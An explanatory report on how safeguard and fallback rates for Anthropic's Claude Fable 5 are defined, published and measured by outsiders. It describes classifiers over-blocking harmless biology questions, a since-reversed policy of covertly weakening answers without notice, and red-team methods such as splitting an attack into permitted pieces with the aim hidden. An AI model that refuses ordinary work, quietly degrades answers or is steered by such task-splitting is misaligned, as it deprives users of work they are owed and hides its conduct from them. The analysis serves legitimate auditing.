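# Independent audits and publication schedules for the safeguard metrics of deployed AI models

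## What are safeguard and fallback metrics?

Safeguard metrics describe how an AI model's safeguards perform once customers are using it. A safeguard is any measure that stops a deployed model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse some requests, filter traffic, limit who gets access and monitor use afterwards. Some also pass requests that a filter has stopped to a less capable model, which answers in place of the one the user chose. This is a fallback, and the fallback rate is the share of sessions, requests or tasks in which one occurs. A session is one continuous conversation or agent run, and may contain one request or hundreds. The publisher of such a figure is almost always the company that measured it and gains from a good result.

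Claude Fable 5 is the best documented case. The American developer Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5. Both run on the same model, which Anthropic considers good enough at hacking and biological research to help an attacker do serious damage. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and at launch only a small group of vetted partners could use it. Fable 5 has the full set and is on general sale, so the safeguards are the main difference between them. The newest version, Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps the same basic design, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

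### The path of one request

When a Claude app user uploads a program and asks Fable 5 to write an attack on it, safety classifiers check the request first. These are separate, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests or outputs in restricted areas. For Fable 5, those areas are offensive cybersecurity, a large part of biology, a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, and distillation (collecting a model's outputs or reasoning to train a competitor). According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. Text the user never typed can therefore trigger a block. The classifiers also check the answer as the model generates it, so a block may come partway through.

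If no classifier fires, Fable 5 handles the request. It may still decline, because Anthropic has also trained it to refuse some requests. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a guide for programmers on Anthropic's developer site, distinguishes these model refusals from classifier blocks, although the customer's software receives both labeled as "refusal".

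If a classifier fires, the outcome depends on the product surface, the channel through which the customer uses the model. In the apps and in Anthropic's coding tool, the system automatically reruns the request on a weaker fallback model, currently Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label with the name of the model that answered. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can turn automatic switching off, and then a block pauses the conversation. Opus's own classifiers can also block the request, and Opus 5 passes some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

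Programmers who call Fable 5 from their own software through the API get a refusal when a request is blocked, unless they have turned fallback on. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal arrives as an ordinary successful response, usually with a field that names the restricted area. Bricken and colleagues stress that there is no account-wide switch, so every call has to request fallback, and a retry button whose code omits the setting will return refusals. For attempts to extract the model's reasoning, Anthropic recommends using no fallback model. Because the same block can end as a fallback in the app and a refusal in the API, a fallback rate that covers both will understate the number of blocks.

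After the first block in a conversation, the API sends later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour, provided they also have fallback turned on. This avoids a predictable second block but makes counting harder. If one block is followed by twenty answers from Opus, the count of blocks is one, the count of requests Opus answered is twenty, and the count of affected sessions is one.

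The unit matters even without such routing. If a classifier blocks one request in a thousand at random, a block will occur in 0.1% of sessions with a single request and in about 9.5% of sessions with a hundred requests (1 − 0.999^100). Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5, fallback in under 5% of sessions, is a rate per session. Converting it into a rate per request requires knowing how long the sessions were and how the blocks clustered.

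A rate also covers only the interventions that somebody records. At launch, Fable 5's safeguard for frontier model development, unlike its other safeguards, limited the quality of the help without notifying the user. Anthropic had disclosed this policy in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, and the software developer Simon Willison described an outcry over it. An Anthropic spokesperson then told Fortune (2026) "We made the wrong tradeoff", and the company changed these interventions into visible fallbacks. Before the change, a user trying to count Fable 5's interventions would have received no notice of these.

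### Four rates from one table

Every request is either harmful or harmless, and the classifier either blocks it or lets it pass. That gives four cells.

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | A: correct block | B: miss (false negative) |
| Harmless request | C: false positive | D: correct pass |

Four rates follow from the counts in these cells:

- The block rate is (A + C) / (A + B + C + D), the share of all requests that the classifier blocks.
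- The false-positive rate is C / (C + D), the share of harmless requests that it blocks.
- The share of blocks that were harmless is C / (A + C).
- Recall is A / (A + B), the share of harmful requests that it catches.

People often confuse the false-positive rate with the share of blocked requests that were harmless. The false-positive rate divides C by all harmless requests, while the share divides it by all blocked requests, so the two can differ a hundredfold. The invented counts below illustrate this for three classifiers run on the same 100,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful.

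| | Classifier X | Classifier Y | Classifier Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, blocked (A) | 190 | 20 | 190 |
| Harmful, passed (B) | 10 | 180 | 10 |
| Harmless, blocked (C) | 810 | 980 | 110 |
| Harmless, passed (D) | 98,990 | 98,820 | 99,690 |
| Block rate | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| False-positive rate | 0.81% | 0.98% | 0.11% |
| Share of blocks that were harmless | 81% | 98% | 37% |
| Recall | 95% | 10% | 95% |

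X and Y have the same block rate, but X catches nearly all harmful requests while Y catches only one in ten. Z has a far lower block rate than either and catches as many harmful requests as X. A reader could not rank the three on safety from their block rates alone.

The reason is that block rate = h × recall + (1 − h) × false-positive rate, where h is the harmful share of all requests. With h at 0.2%, as in the table, raising recall from 0 to 100% adds only 0.2 percentage points to the block rate, and the rest of the block rate comes from harmless requests. The exception is when the block rate is lower than h. Recall then cannot exceed the block rate divided by h, because a classifier that blocks 100 requests can catch at most 100 of the 200 harmful ones. Using that bound requires knowing h, which includes the harmful requests the classifier missed.

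The cells also differ in how hard they are to fill. A developer can calculate the block rate from its logs, and staff can estimate how many blocked requests were harmless by reviewing a sample. Cell B is much harder to fill because its requests are unmarked and mixed in with far more ordinary requests that also passed.

Much of cybersecurity and biology is dual use, meaning that the same request may serve a defender or an attacker, so developers must decide which row each request belongs in. In a companion post on its safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break into a client's systems). It expects to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still blocks a large fraction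 of them. Benign uses, such as debugging, should pass.

A security professional hired to test a client's network will be blocked and will consider the block a false positive. By Anthropic's definition, the classifier worked correctly, because the company counts a block as a false positive only when the content is outside the restricted scope. Reclassifying low-risk dual use from harmless to harmful would change both the false-positive rate and recall without changing how any request is handled.

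### The safety margin

The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a developer deliberately blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid the classifiers, and the company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

A simple comparison of expected harms shows why that can be reasonable. Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful, a miss does M units of harm, and a false positive does F. Blocking does less expected harm when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or when p exceeds F / (F + M). If a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false positive, the developer should block everything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, and near that boundary about 999 in 1,000 blocked requests will be harmless. Fallback widens the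 margin further by making F smaller, because a user who gets an answer from Opus loses less than one who gets nothing. The width of a defensible margin depends almost entirely on M, but nobody has a good estimate of the harm done by missing a request for help with a pathogen.

Biology was the extreme case, with Anthropic blocking almost all biology requests on Fable 5 at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that legitimate and dangerous work can look the same. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic could release a crude, broad classifier immediately, whereas waiting for a precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it and let most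 everyday health and educational questions through. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5.

The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a safeguard. A minor jailbreak may unlock only a request that Anthropic had blocked out of caution, while the dangerous requests stay blocked. Tightening safeguards against jailbreaks also affects harmless requests. After outsiders reported one jailbreak in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests.

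A developer can bring false positives down again by building a classifier that separates harmful from harmless more accurately, or by loosening the cut-off and accepting more misses. Both lower the block rate. In Anthropic's early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the company says the safeguards are as robust as before. That may well be right, but the drop in blocks isn't evidence for it, because a looser cut-off would have produced the same drop.

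### Who relies on which figure

Customers pay for the stronger model and want to know how often they will get the weaker one. They need the false-positive rate for their own kind of work. An average over all users is of little help to a biologist, and Anthropic itself advised against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research. As of September 2026, Anthropic also bills customers for some requests in biology, distillation and frontier model development that it blocks before producing any output. Its reason is that its false-positive rates are lowest in those areas, which customers cannot verify from their bills.

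Researchers who test Fable 5 need to know which system produced each answer. Inspect, the testing software of UK AISI (the British government's AI Security Institute), lets a tester name the models that may answer when Fable 5's classifiers block a request. A score for "Fable 5" is partly a score for Opus if fallback is on, and a blocked task may count as a failure if it is off. Neither score measures the underlying model alone, so a published result needs to include the fallback setting and the number of blocks.

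Governments and the public care mostly about recall and how bad the misses are. On June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. The company maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work, which weaker models could also do. The dispute was about what got past the safeguards and how much it would help an attacker, and a block rate could not have settled either question.

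CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. This was an evaluation, which tests how a model or safeguard behaves. An audit is an independent check of a stated claim against agreed criteria. The auditor works from the company's own records and publishes an opinion. To audit a claim that fallbacks occur in under 5% of sessions, the parties would first have to agree on what counts as a session and as a fallback, and the auditor would then recompute the rate from the logs. Assurance is how much confidence the opinion gives its reader. An auditor with the complete logs can offer more assurance than one with only the company's summary.

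## What have developers reported, and what do the figures leave out?

Between June and September 2026, Anthropic published one overall fallback rate for Fable 5, an estimate for a safeguard invisible to users, and several percentage reductions. The table lists each figure with the details needed to recompute it. The September figures come from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the model's first upgrade. Claude.ai is Anthropic's chat app, Claude Code is its coding tool, and Cowork is its agent for office work.

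| Date | Figure | Unit | Period | Baseline | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fallback in under 5% of sessions, on average | Session | Not stated ("early data") | None (a level) | Not stated |
| June 9 | Safeguard on frontier model development affects about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organizations | "Traffic", undefined | Not stated | None (a level) | Anthropic's estimate, no explanation |
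| August 7 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fallback | Not stated in the main text | Classifier before the update | "In our testing" |
| August 7 | Total fallbacks down about 67% on Claude.ai, 55% on Cowork, 17% on Claude Code and 7% on the API (unconfirmed) | Fallback | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| September 1 | About 60% fewer interventions by the cybersecurity safeguards | Interventions per Claude Code session | Not stated | "Previous safeguards on Fable 5" | Not stated |
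| September 1 | Biology safeguards fire 85% less often on benign elementary biology and medical requests | Benign request | Not stated | Safeguards at launch | Not stated |

The four figures by product surface are less well supported than the other rows. The main text of Anthropic's August post gives only the 85% figure, so the four remain unconfirmed, and any calculation based on them holds only if they are correct.

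All of these figures are Anthropic's, so they can't be used to rank the company against OpenAI, Google or any other developer. Another developer's fallback rate would be comparable only if it used the same unit and treated refusals the same way.

### Fallback in under 5% of sessions

Anthropic published the launch figure on the day Fable 5 went on sale, so the "early data" behind it must predate general use. Anthropic didn't say whether the data came from customers with early access, its own staff, or older traffic replayed through the new classifiers. The early testers it named include the payments company Stripe, which used Fable 5 to migrate a very large codebase, and the trading firm IMC. If the data came mainly from customers like these, it would contain few questions about viruses or lab results, and the rate for the general public could be quite different.

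The share of sessions interrupted also depends on session length. If each request independently has a 0.2% chance of being flagged by the classifiers, 3.9% of sessions with 20 requests will be interrupted, and 33% of sessions with 200. If 97% of sessions are short and 3% are long, the average interruption rate is 4.8%. A reported figure of "under 5%" would be true, but a programmer who only runs long sessions would still lose access to Fable 5 in one session out of three.

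Flags are unlikely to be independent, because someone working on malware or vaccines will ask many related questions in a row. If flags came in runs of ten, the same 0.2% would affect only about 4% of the 200-request sessions. The share of long sessions affected may therefore be much lower than the simple calculation suggests, but this can't be checked from the launch figure.

The average can also hide a group for whom the model barely works. Suppose 2% of sessions concern biology and 90% of those fall back, compared with 2% of all other sessions. The average would be 3.8% (0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 2%). Biologists would rarely get an answer from Fable 5, yet the launch figure would still be accurate. The 90% is invented, but it is consistent with Anthropic blocking almost all biology at launch.

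Blocked users may also stop using a model. If half of the biologists in that example gave up on Fable 5, the average would fall from 3.8% to 2.9% with no change to any classifier. There is some sign of this. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's access programs will have a similar effect as they grow, because they move vetted biologists and security professionals from Fable to Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards.

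### The safeguard that users could not see

The launch rate left out the safeguard on frontier model development, which at first weakened answers without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card passage, which Anthropic has since rewritten. The safeguard covered requests such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic would weaken the answers by altering the prompt, pushing the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or adjusting a small number of its weights. These sessions contained no fallback, so by Anthropic's wording they belonged to the 95% or more in which Fable 5 performed at full strength.

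Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The effect on those organizations could be large, depending on their share of all traffic, which Anthropic didn't publish. If they produced 0.1% of traffic, Anthropic would be weakening its responses to about 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users who produced 3%, the figure would be about 1%.

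The critics included people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quoted Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly.

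*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's argument for secrecy. Anthropic argued that someone who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it passes, so a visible safeguard has to withstand probing and takes time to build. An invisible safeguard, it said, can have a narrower target and produce very few false positives. The point about attackers is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents honest users from telling a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one, and nobody outside the company can test the claim about false positives.

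Anthropic made the safeguard visible within two days, on June 11, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company spokesperson warned in Goldman's article that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers.

The 0.03% estimate therefore may not apply to the visible version, which may well have a broader target. Anthropic removed the number from the revised passage and wrote only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. Users can now see each intervention, but the public knows less than before about how many there are. The change also means that fallback rates measured after June 11 include a category that the launch figure excluded.

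### The reductions of August and September

The split by product surface, if correct, shows how differently one update can affect customers. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on every surface and nothing else changed, the percentage drop in a surface's total fallbacks is 85% of biology's share of that total before the update, so dividing the drop by 0.85 gives the share.

| Product surface | Drop in total fallbacks | Implied share of biology before the update |
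|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| API | 7% | 8% |

On these assumptions, biology accounted for about four in five fallbacks in the chat app, probably in large part because people were asking about symptoms and test results, and for about one in twelve on the API. A company that calls Fable 5 from its own software would have noticed little difference after an update that Anthropic described as an 85% reduction across its product surfaces.

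None of these percentages gives the current rate. A 67% cut could mean a fall from 9% to 3% or from 1.5% to 0.5%. The only overall rate Anthropic has published is the launch average. If that average was just under 5%, and sessions with a fallback fell in proportion to fallbacks, the average after the August update would be between about 1.7% and 4.7%, depending on which surfaces produced most of the fallbacks. This range does not account for any other changes since launch, and Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifier before Fable 5 returned from the June suspension.

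That tightening also means the September figure may not measure the reduction since launch. Anthropic compared the new cybersecurity safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5", which may not be the ones the model launched with. If the stricter classifier had raised interventions by half, for example, a 60% cut would leave them at 60% of the launch level (1.5 × 0.4), a reduction of 40% since launch. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 does compare false positives with those at launch, but it describes the difference in words and charts and doesn't repeat the 60% figure.

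Anthropic also used the 60% for two different quantities. In one passage of the announcement it is the reduction in false positives, and in another it is the reduction in interventions per Claude Code session. These would be the same only if false positives and correct blocks had fallen in the same proportion. There is reason to doubt that, because part of the reduction comes from a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards were designed to block. Those blocks were correct under the old rules, so removing them lowers the number of interventions without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic hasn't published how much of the 60% comes from the new policy and how much from better classification.

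The 85% figure also changed meaning. In August it referred to all biology-related fallbacks, and in September to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true only if nearly all biology fallbacks came from elementary questions, or if fallbacks on research questions fell just as steeply. For example, if elementary questions made up 70% of biology fallbacks and the rest stayed the same, an 85% cut in the elementary ones would reduce the total by about 60%. Axios then reported that "medical or biology questions" would have 85% fewer interventions. A virologist who read that could easily expect fewer interventions, although Anthropic was still sending virology requests to Opus.

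The reported reductions can't be combined into one figure because they measure different things. Fable 5.1 had 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions in Claude Code than Fable 5, while Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. Combining them would give a total reduction of 82%, which doesn't describe any group of users.

### What the tests in the system cards add

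Because harmful requests are so rare, the safeguard could have started missing more of them with little effect on the August reduction in fallbacks. If 20 of 10,000 biology fallbacks had blocked dangerous requests, an update that released 8,500 harmless requests and no dangerous ones would reduce fallbacks by 85.0%. If it also released 10 of the dangerous ones, the reduction would be 85.1%. Anthropic would report "about 85%" either way, even though in the second case the safeguard would miss half of the dangerous requests it had previously caught. Anthropic wrote that it had verified that the new classifier in the August update would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no miss rate.

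The system cards contain better evidence, though all of it comes from tests. Anthropic tested Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets a vulnerable version of the engine and up to 300 turns to build a working attack. The cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%, after an average of 27 turns.

The catch rate here also depends on the unit counted. The safeguards caught almost every attempt, but they let about 26 turns pass for each one they flagged. Many of those early turns were probably harmless preparation, such as reading code, so the per-turn rate isn't a fair measure of recall. A reader would want to know how close the model had come to a working attack when the safeguards flagged it. Anthropic's launch post reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress in a set of cybersecurity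 evaluations, but those evaluations did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports recall on a set of harmful cybersecurity examples. The classifiers "fully saturate" this test, which means they flag essentially everything in it. The accompanying text doesn't explain how many examples there were or where they came from. Their source matters because Anthropic trains the classifiers on harmful exchanges it has collected and on variations of them. If the test was built from similar material, a high score is weak evidence that the classifiers would catch an attacker who tries something new. A saturated test also can't show whether one version is better than another.

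To measure blocks on legitimate work, Anthropic had a language model sort samples of real traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. I find this comparison more informative than the 60% figure because it separates harmless work from the rest before counting blocks.

The samples also have limits. The defensive coding samples came from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, whose requests may differ from those of Fable users. The vulnerability search samples came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had flagged, so they exclude any search the probes missed. If the sorting model misclassifies a disguised attack as defensive work, the test will count letting it through as a success.

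The same document also reports tests of the model's own refusals, with the production classifiers switched off. The prompts span 16 policy areas and seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused 0% of harmless prompts on the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. Customers would be badly misled if they took these figures for the product's false-positive rate, because the blocks they complain about come from the classifiers.

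Misses can rise from one version to the next. In the same release for which Anthropic announced fewer interventions, another of its safeguards missed more harmful prompts on the API. There, without the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai, the share of harmful prompts that received some harmful help was about 3.1% for Fable 5 and 5.3% for Fable 5.1. On Claude.ai, it was about 0.5% for both. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failing answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. The test doesn't measure the cybersecurity and biology classifiers.

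Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. The firm 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and received nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, which builds automated attackers, tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two of the dual-use ones.

Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. In ten of them, the testers hid the overall aim from Fable 5.1 and divided the task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a fix and its test, or an explanation of a type of vulnerability. Four of those ten produced a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the critical parts.

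Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. Confirming this would require testing the weaker models on the same tasks. Either way, these four attacks would not appear in a recall figure that counts individual requests, because the safeguards were supposed to allow each request to Fable 5.1.

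## What can outsiders measure without the developer's help?

Anyone with an API account can send Fable 5 a fixed set of prompts and count how many are blocked. Several testing companies did this around the launch in June 2026, and some repeated it on later versions. The block rates they measured range from 2% to nearly 100%, mostly because their prompts asked about different things.

Outside testers can miscount how often a safeguard blocks a request or switches models. Claude Code logs a switch to Opus as a separate event, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model had answered, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On the API, a refusal looks like a successful call. *Fable 5 out-fights every rival on the board* (2026), from the software company Caura.ai, describes a test run that logged 110 successes out of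 110 for Fable 5. When the company reran some of the questions, four came back as empty refusals, all on basic biology such as the difference between DNA and RNA. A tester who misses these refusals will report a block rate of zero and an unexpectedly low biology score.

### Block rates on fixed sets of prompts

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before release with access from Anthropic. It ran the ten benchmarks in its Intelligence Index with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model and recorded a fallback in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. The rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 2% on GDPval-AA, which consists of realistic office work.

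Vals AI, another testing company, got so many refusals on biology and cybersecurity questions that it also turned on fallback to Opus 4.8. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists four benchmarks as the main ones affected, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The DeepLearning.AI article reports a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. It also gives scores that count every refusal as a failure. Under that scoring, the overall Vals Index fell slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, while the GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which lowered the model's rank on that benchmark from second to 94th.

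The GPQA scores also give a rough block rate. The 37.6-point drop is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus answered correctly. If Opus got about nine in ten of the refused questions right, the classifiers blocked roughly 40% of the set. Biology makes up about a tenth of GPQA Diamond, so most of the blocked questions must have been in chemistry or physics.

Longer tasks contain more material that could trigger the classifiers. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from projects that professionals had already completed, such as financial filings and machine-tool programs. An agent works on a virtual computer for up to five hours, and code checks most of the results. Fable 5 passed 22.0% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 24.0%, each in its developer's coding tool.

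According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 refused about 35% of these tasks, often switching to Opus partway through. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those that Opus took over. Weighted by the 35% share, these rates give a combined pass rate of 21.0%. The published rate is 22.0%, a difference of one or two tasks on a public set of about 150. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure how much the safeguards lowered performance. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* leaderboard now uses a revised set of 122 tasks, so the June scores aren't comparable with newer ones.

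Tests of Fable 5.1 in September found the same dependence on subject. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model fell back to Opus models on 23 of 267 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. On SRE Bench, named after site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running, it fell back on 195 of 262. The two published scores imply that Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 SRE tasks it handled alone (42%), and that 32 of the 195 tasks with fallback were solved (16%). The caveat about harder tasks applies here too.

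*When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, from the biology software company LatchBio, covers 10,552 runs on the company's own benchmarks. Fable 5.1 refused nearly all work on pathogens and answered only 7 of 100 tasks in one therapeutics test, but it never refused work on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. The refusal rate also depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds results back to it. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of runs in Claude Code and 49.3% in a harness called Pi.

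LatchBio didn't establish why. One possible reason is that each harness adds its own instructions, which the classifiers read along with the task. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis, typically after four commands. A test built only from short questions would miss these refusals.

| Tester | Model | Prompts | Unit | Share blocked or diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
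| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 | Office work (GDPval-AA) | Task | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis | Fable 5 | Intelligence Index | Task | About 8% |
| Sun and colleagues | Fable 5 | Long professional projects | Task | About 35%, per DeepLearning.AI |
| Vals AI | Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Task | 9% |
| Vals AI | Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench | Task | 74% |
| LatchBio | Fable 5.1 | SpatialBench-Verified, Claude Code | Run | 16.8% |
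| LatchBio | Fable 5.1 | SpatialBench-Verified, Pi | Run | 49.3% |

ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined in June to run its verified tests on Fable 5. Its private questions are useful only while developers haven't seen them, and Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Fable 5 for at least 30 days by default, on every platform that offers the model. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test without handing over the questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the models on ARC-AGI-3, so some Fable 5 result evidently existed by the time Opus 5 came out in July.

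Anthropic's retention rule is a bigger obstacle for tests of safeguards than for tests of ability. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them or its automated safety systems have flagged them. The prompts in a good safeguard test are the most likely to be flagged, so a tester who wants to reuse a secret set of prompts has to assume that Anthropic may keep some of them for longer.

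### Why "under 5% of sessions" survives all of this

Anthropic's launch rate is an average over its customers' sessions, while each rate in the table is an average over prompts that a tester chose. Artificial Analysis reports rates of 2% on office work and 9% on hard academic questions. A mixture of the two stays under 5% until the academic questions make up 43% of it, and few companies' traffic includes that large a share of them.

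Even a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity would be consistent with Anthropic's average if these subjects made up less than about 3% of sessions and only 2% of the other sessions fell back. Outsiders who trust that average and the refusal rates from Vals AI can conclude that only a few percent of sessions at launch touched the blocked parts of these subjects.

Much of the remaining difference comes from whether blocks are counted per request or per task. On the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 worked for more than an hour per task on average. If a task takes 100 requests and the blocks are independent, a block rate of 0.43% per request would interrupt 35% of tasks.

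A change of unit can also look like an improvement. In September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models had produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens (the word fragments in which models write) on the Intelligence Index. June's figure of 8% was a share of tasks. If the diverted tasks were short science questions that took half as many output tokens, on average, as the other tasks, 8% of tasks would account for about 4% of the tokens with no change to the classifiers.

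An individual user's experience can differ greatly from the average. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* describes a bug report by Mike Famulare, a disease modeler at the Gates Foundation, who said Fable 5 switched to Opus on the first turn of essentially every session on his account, even after a greeting. The most likely cause is other text that the classifiers process along with the greeting, such as project files or memory, though the bug report alone isn't enough to confirm this. The Register asked Anthropic to quantify refusals and got no immediate response.

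Anthropic's figure could still be wrong. Tests on chosen prompts can't establish that, whatever rate they find.

### Looking for false positives with harmless questions

Testers can measure false positives on their own prompts because they know which ones are harmless. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* is a small example of how to do this. The report is self-published and anonymous, and nobody appears to have reviewed it, so its numbers deserve less trust than its design.

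The probe used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Three subjects (mathematics, philosophy and econometrics) were unrelated to any restricted area, so any block there would be a clear error. Three were ordinary coursework close to biology and chemistry. The tester expected blocks in the last two, virology and computer security. Each question ran in a separate Claude Code session with the same instruction to reply with only a letter, and a script sorted the outcomes by error message, so the sorting did not depend on anyone's judgment.

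The same 120 questions then went to Opus 4.8 through the same software, to check whether the instruction, the software or bad wording had caused the blocks. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, so the blocks came from something specific to Fable 5. Opus 4.8 has its own classifiers, so this control compares two products and doesn't provide a baseline without safeguards.

| Subject | Fable 5 blocked | Opus 4.8 blocked |
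|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The headline false-positive rate of 36% (43 of 120) depends on the choice of subjects, since more mathematics questions would lower it and more biology questions would raise it. The report also emphasizes that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology (15 of 15 questions versus 11 of 15). This is weak evidence of a real difference, because a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The classifier blocked no computer security questions, but the true rate could still be up to about 20%, and exam questions about security concepts are very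 different from the hands-on requests that the cybersecurity classifiers target.

The contrast between biology and the unrelated subjects holds up. It fits the wide safety margin Anthropic set for biology at launch, so many of the biology blocks were probably deliberate.

The report opens with the caveat that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change without any change to the model, so the reported rates describe one configuration at one moment. A tester who repeated the same 120 questions under the same model name could get a completely different result and would have no way of knowing when the classifier had changed.

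### Working out which model answered

All these counts depend on the product disclosing blocks. A label might be missing, especially when a customer reaches the model through another company's software. In *Claude Fable 5, take two* (2026), Luca Compagna of the security company Endor Labs describes running Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks through the programming tool Cursor. He saw no fallback to Opus, but he couldn't rule one out because he hadn't checked well enough whether it would have been visible.

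A low score doesn't show that a weaker model answered, because the harness also affects the score. In the same tests, Fable 5 produced working code for 72.6% of tasks in Cursor and 59.8% in Claude Code.

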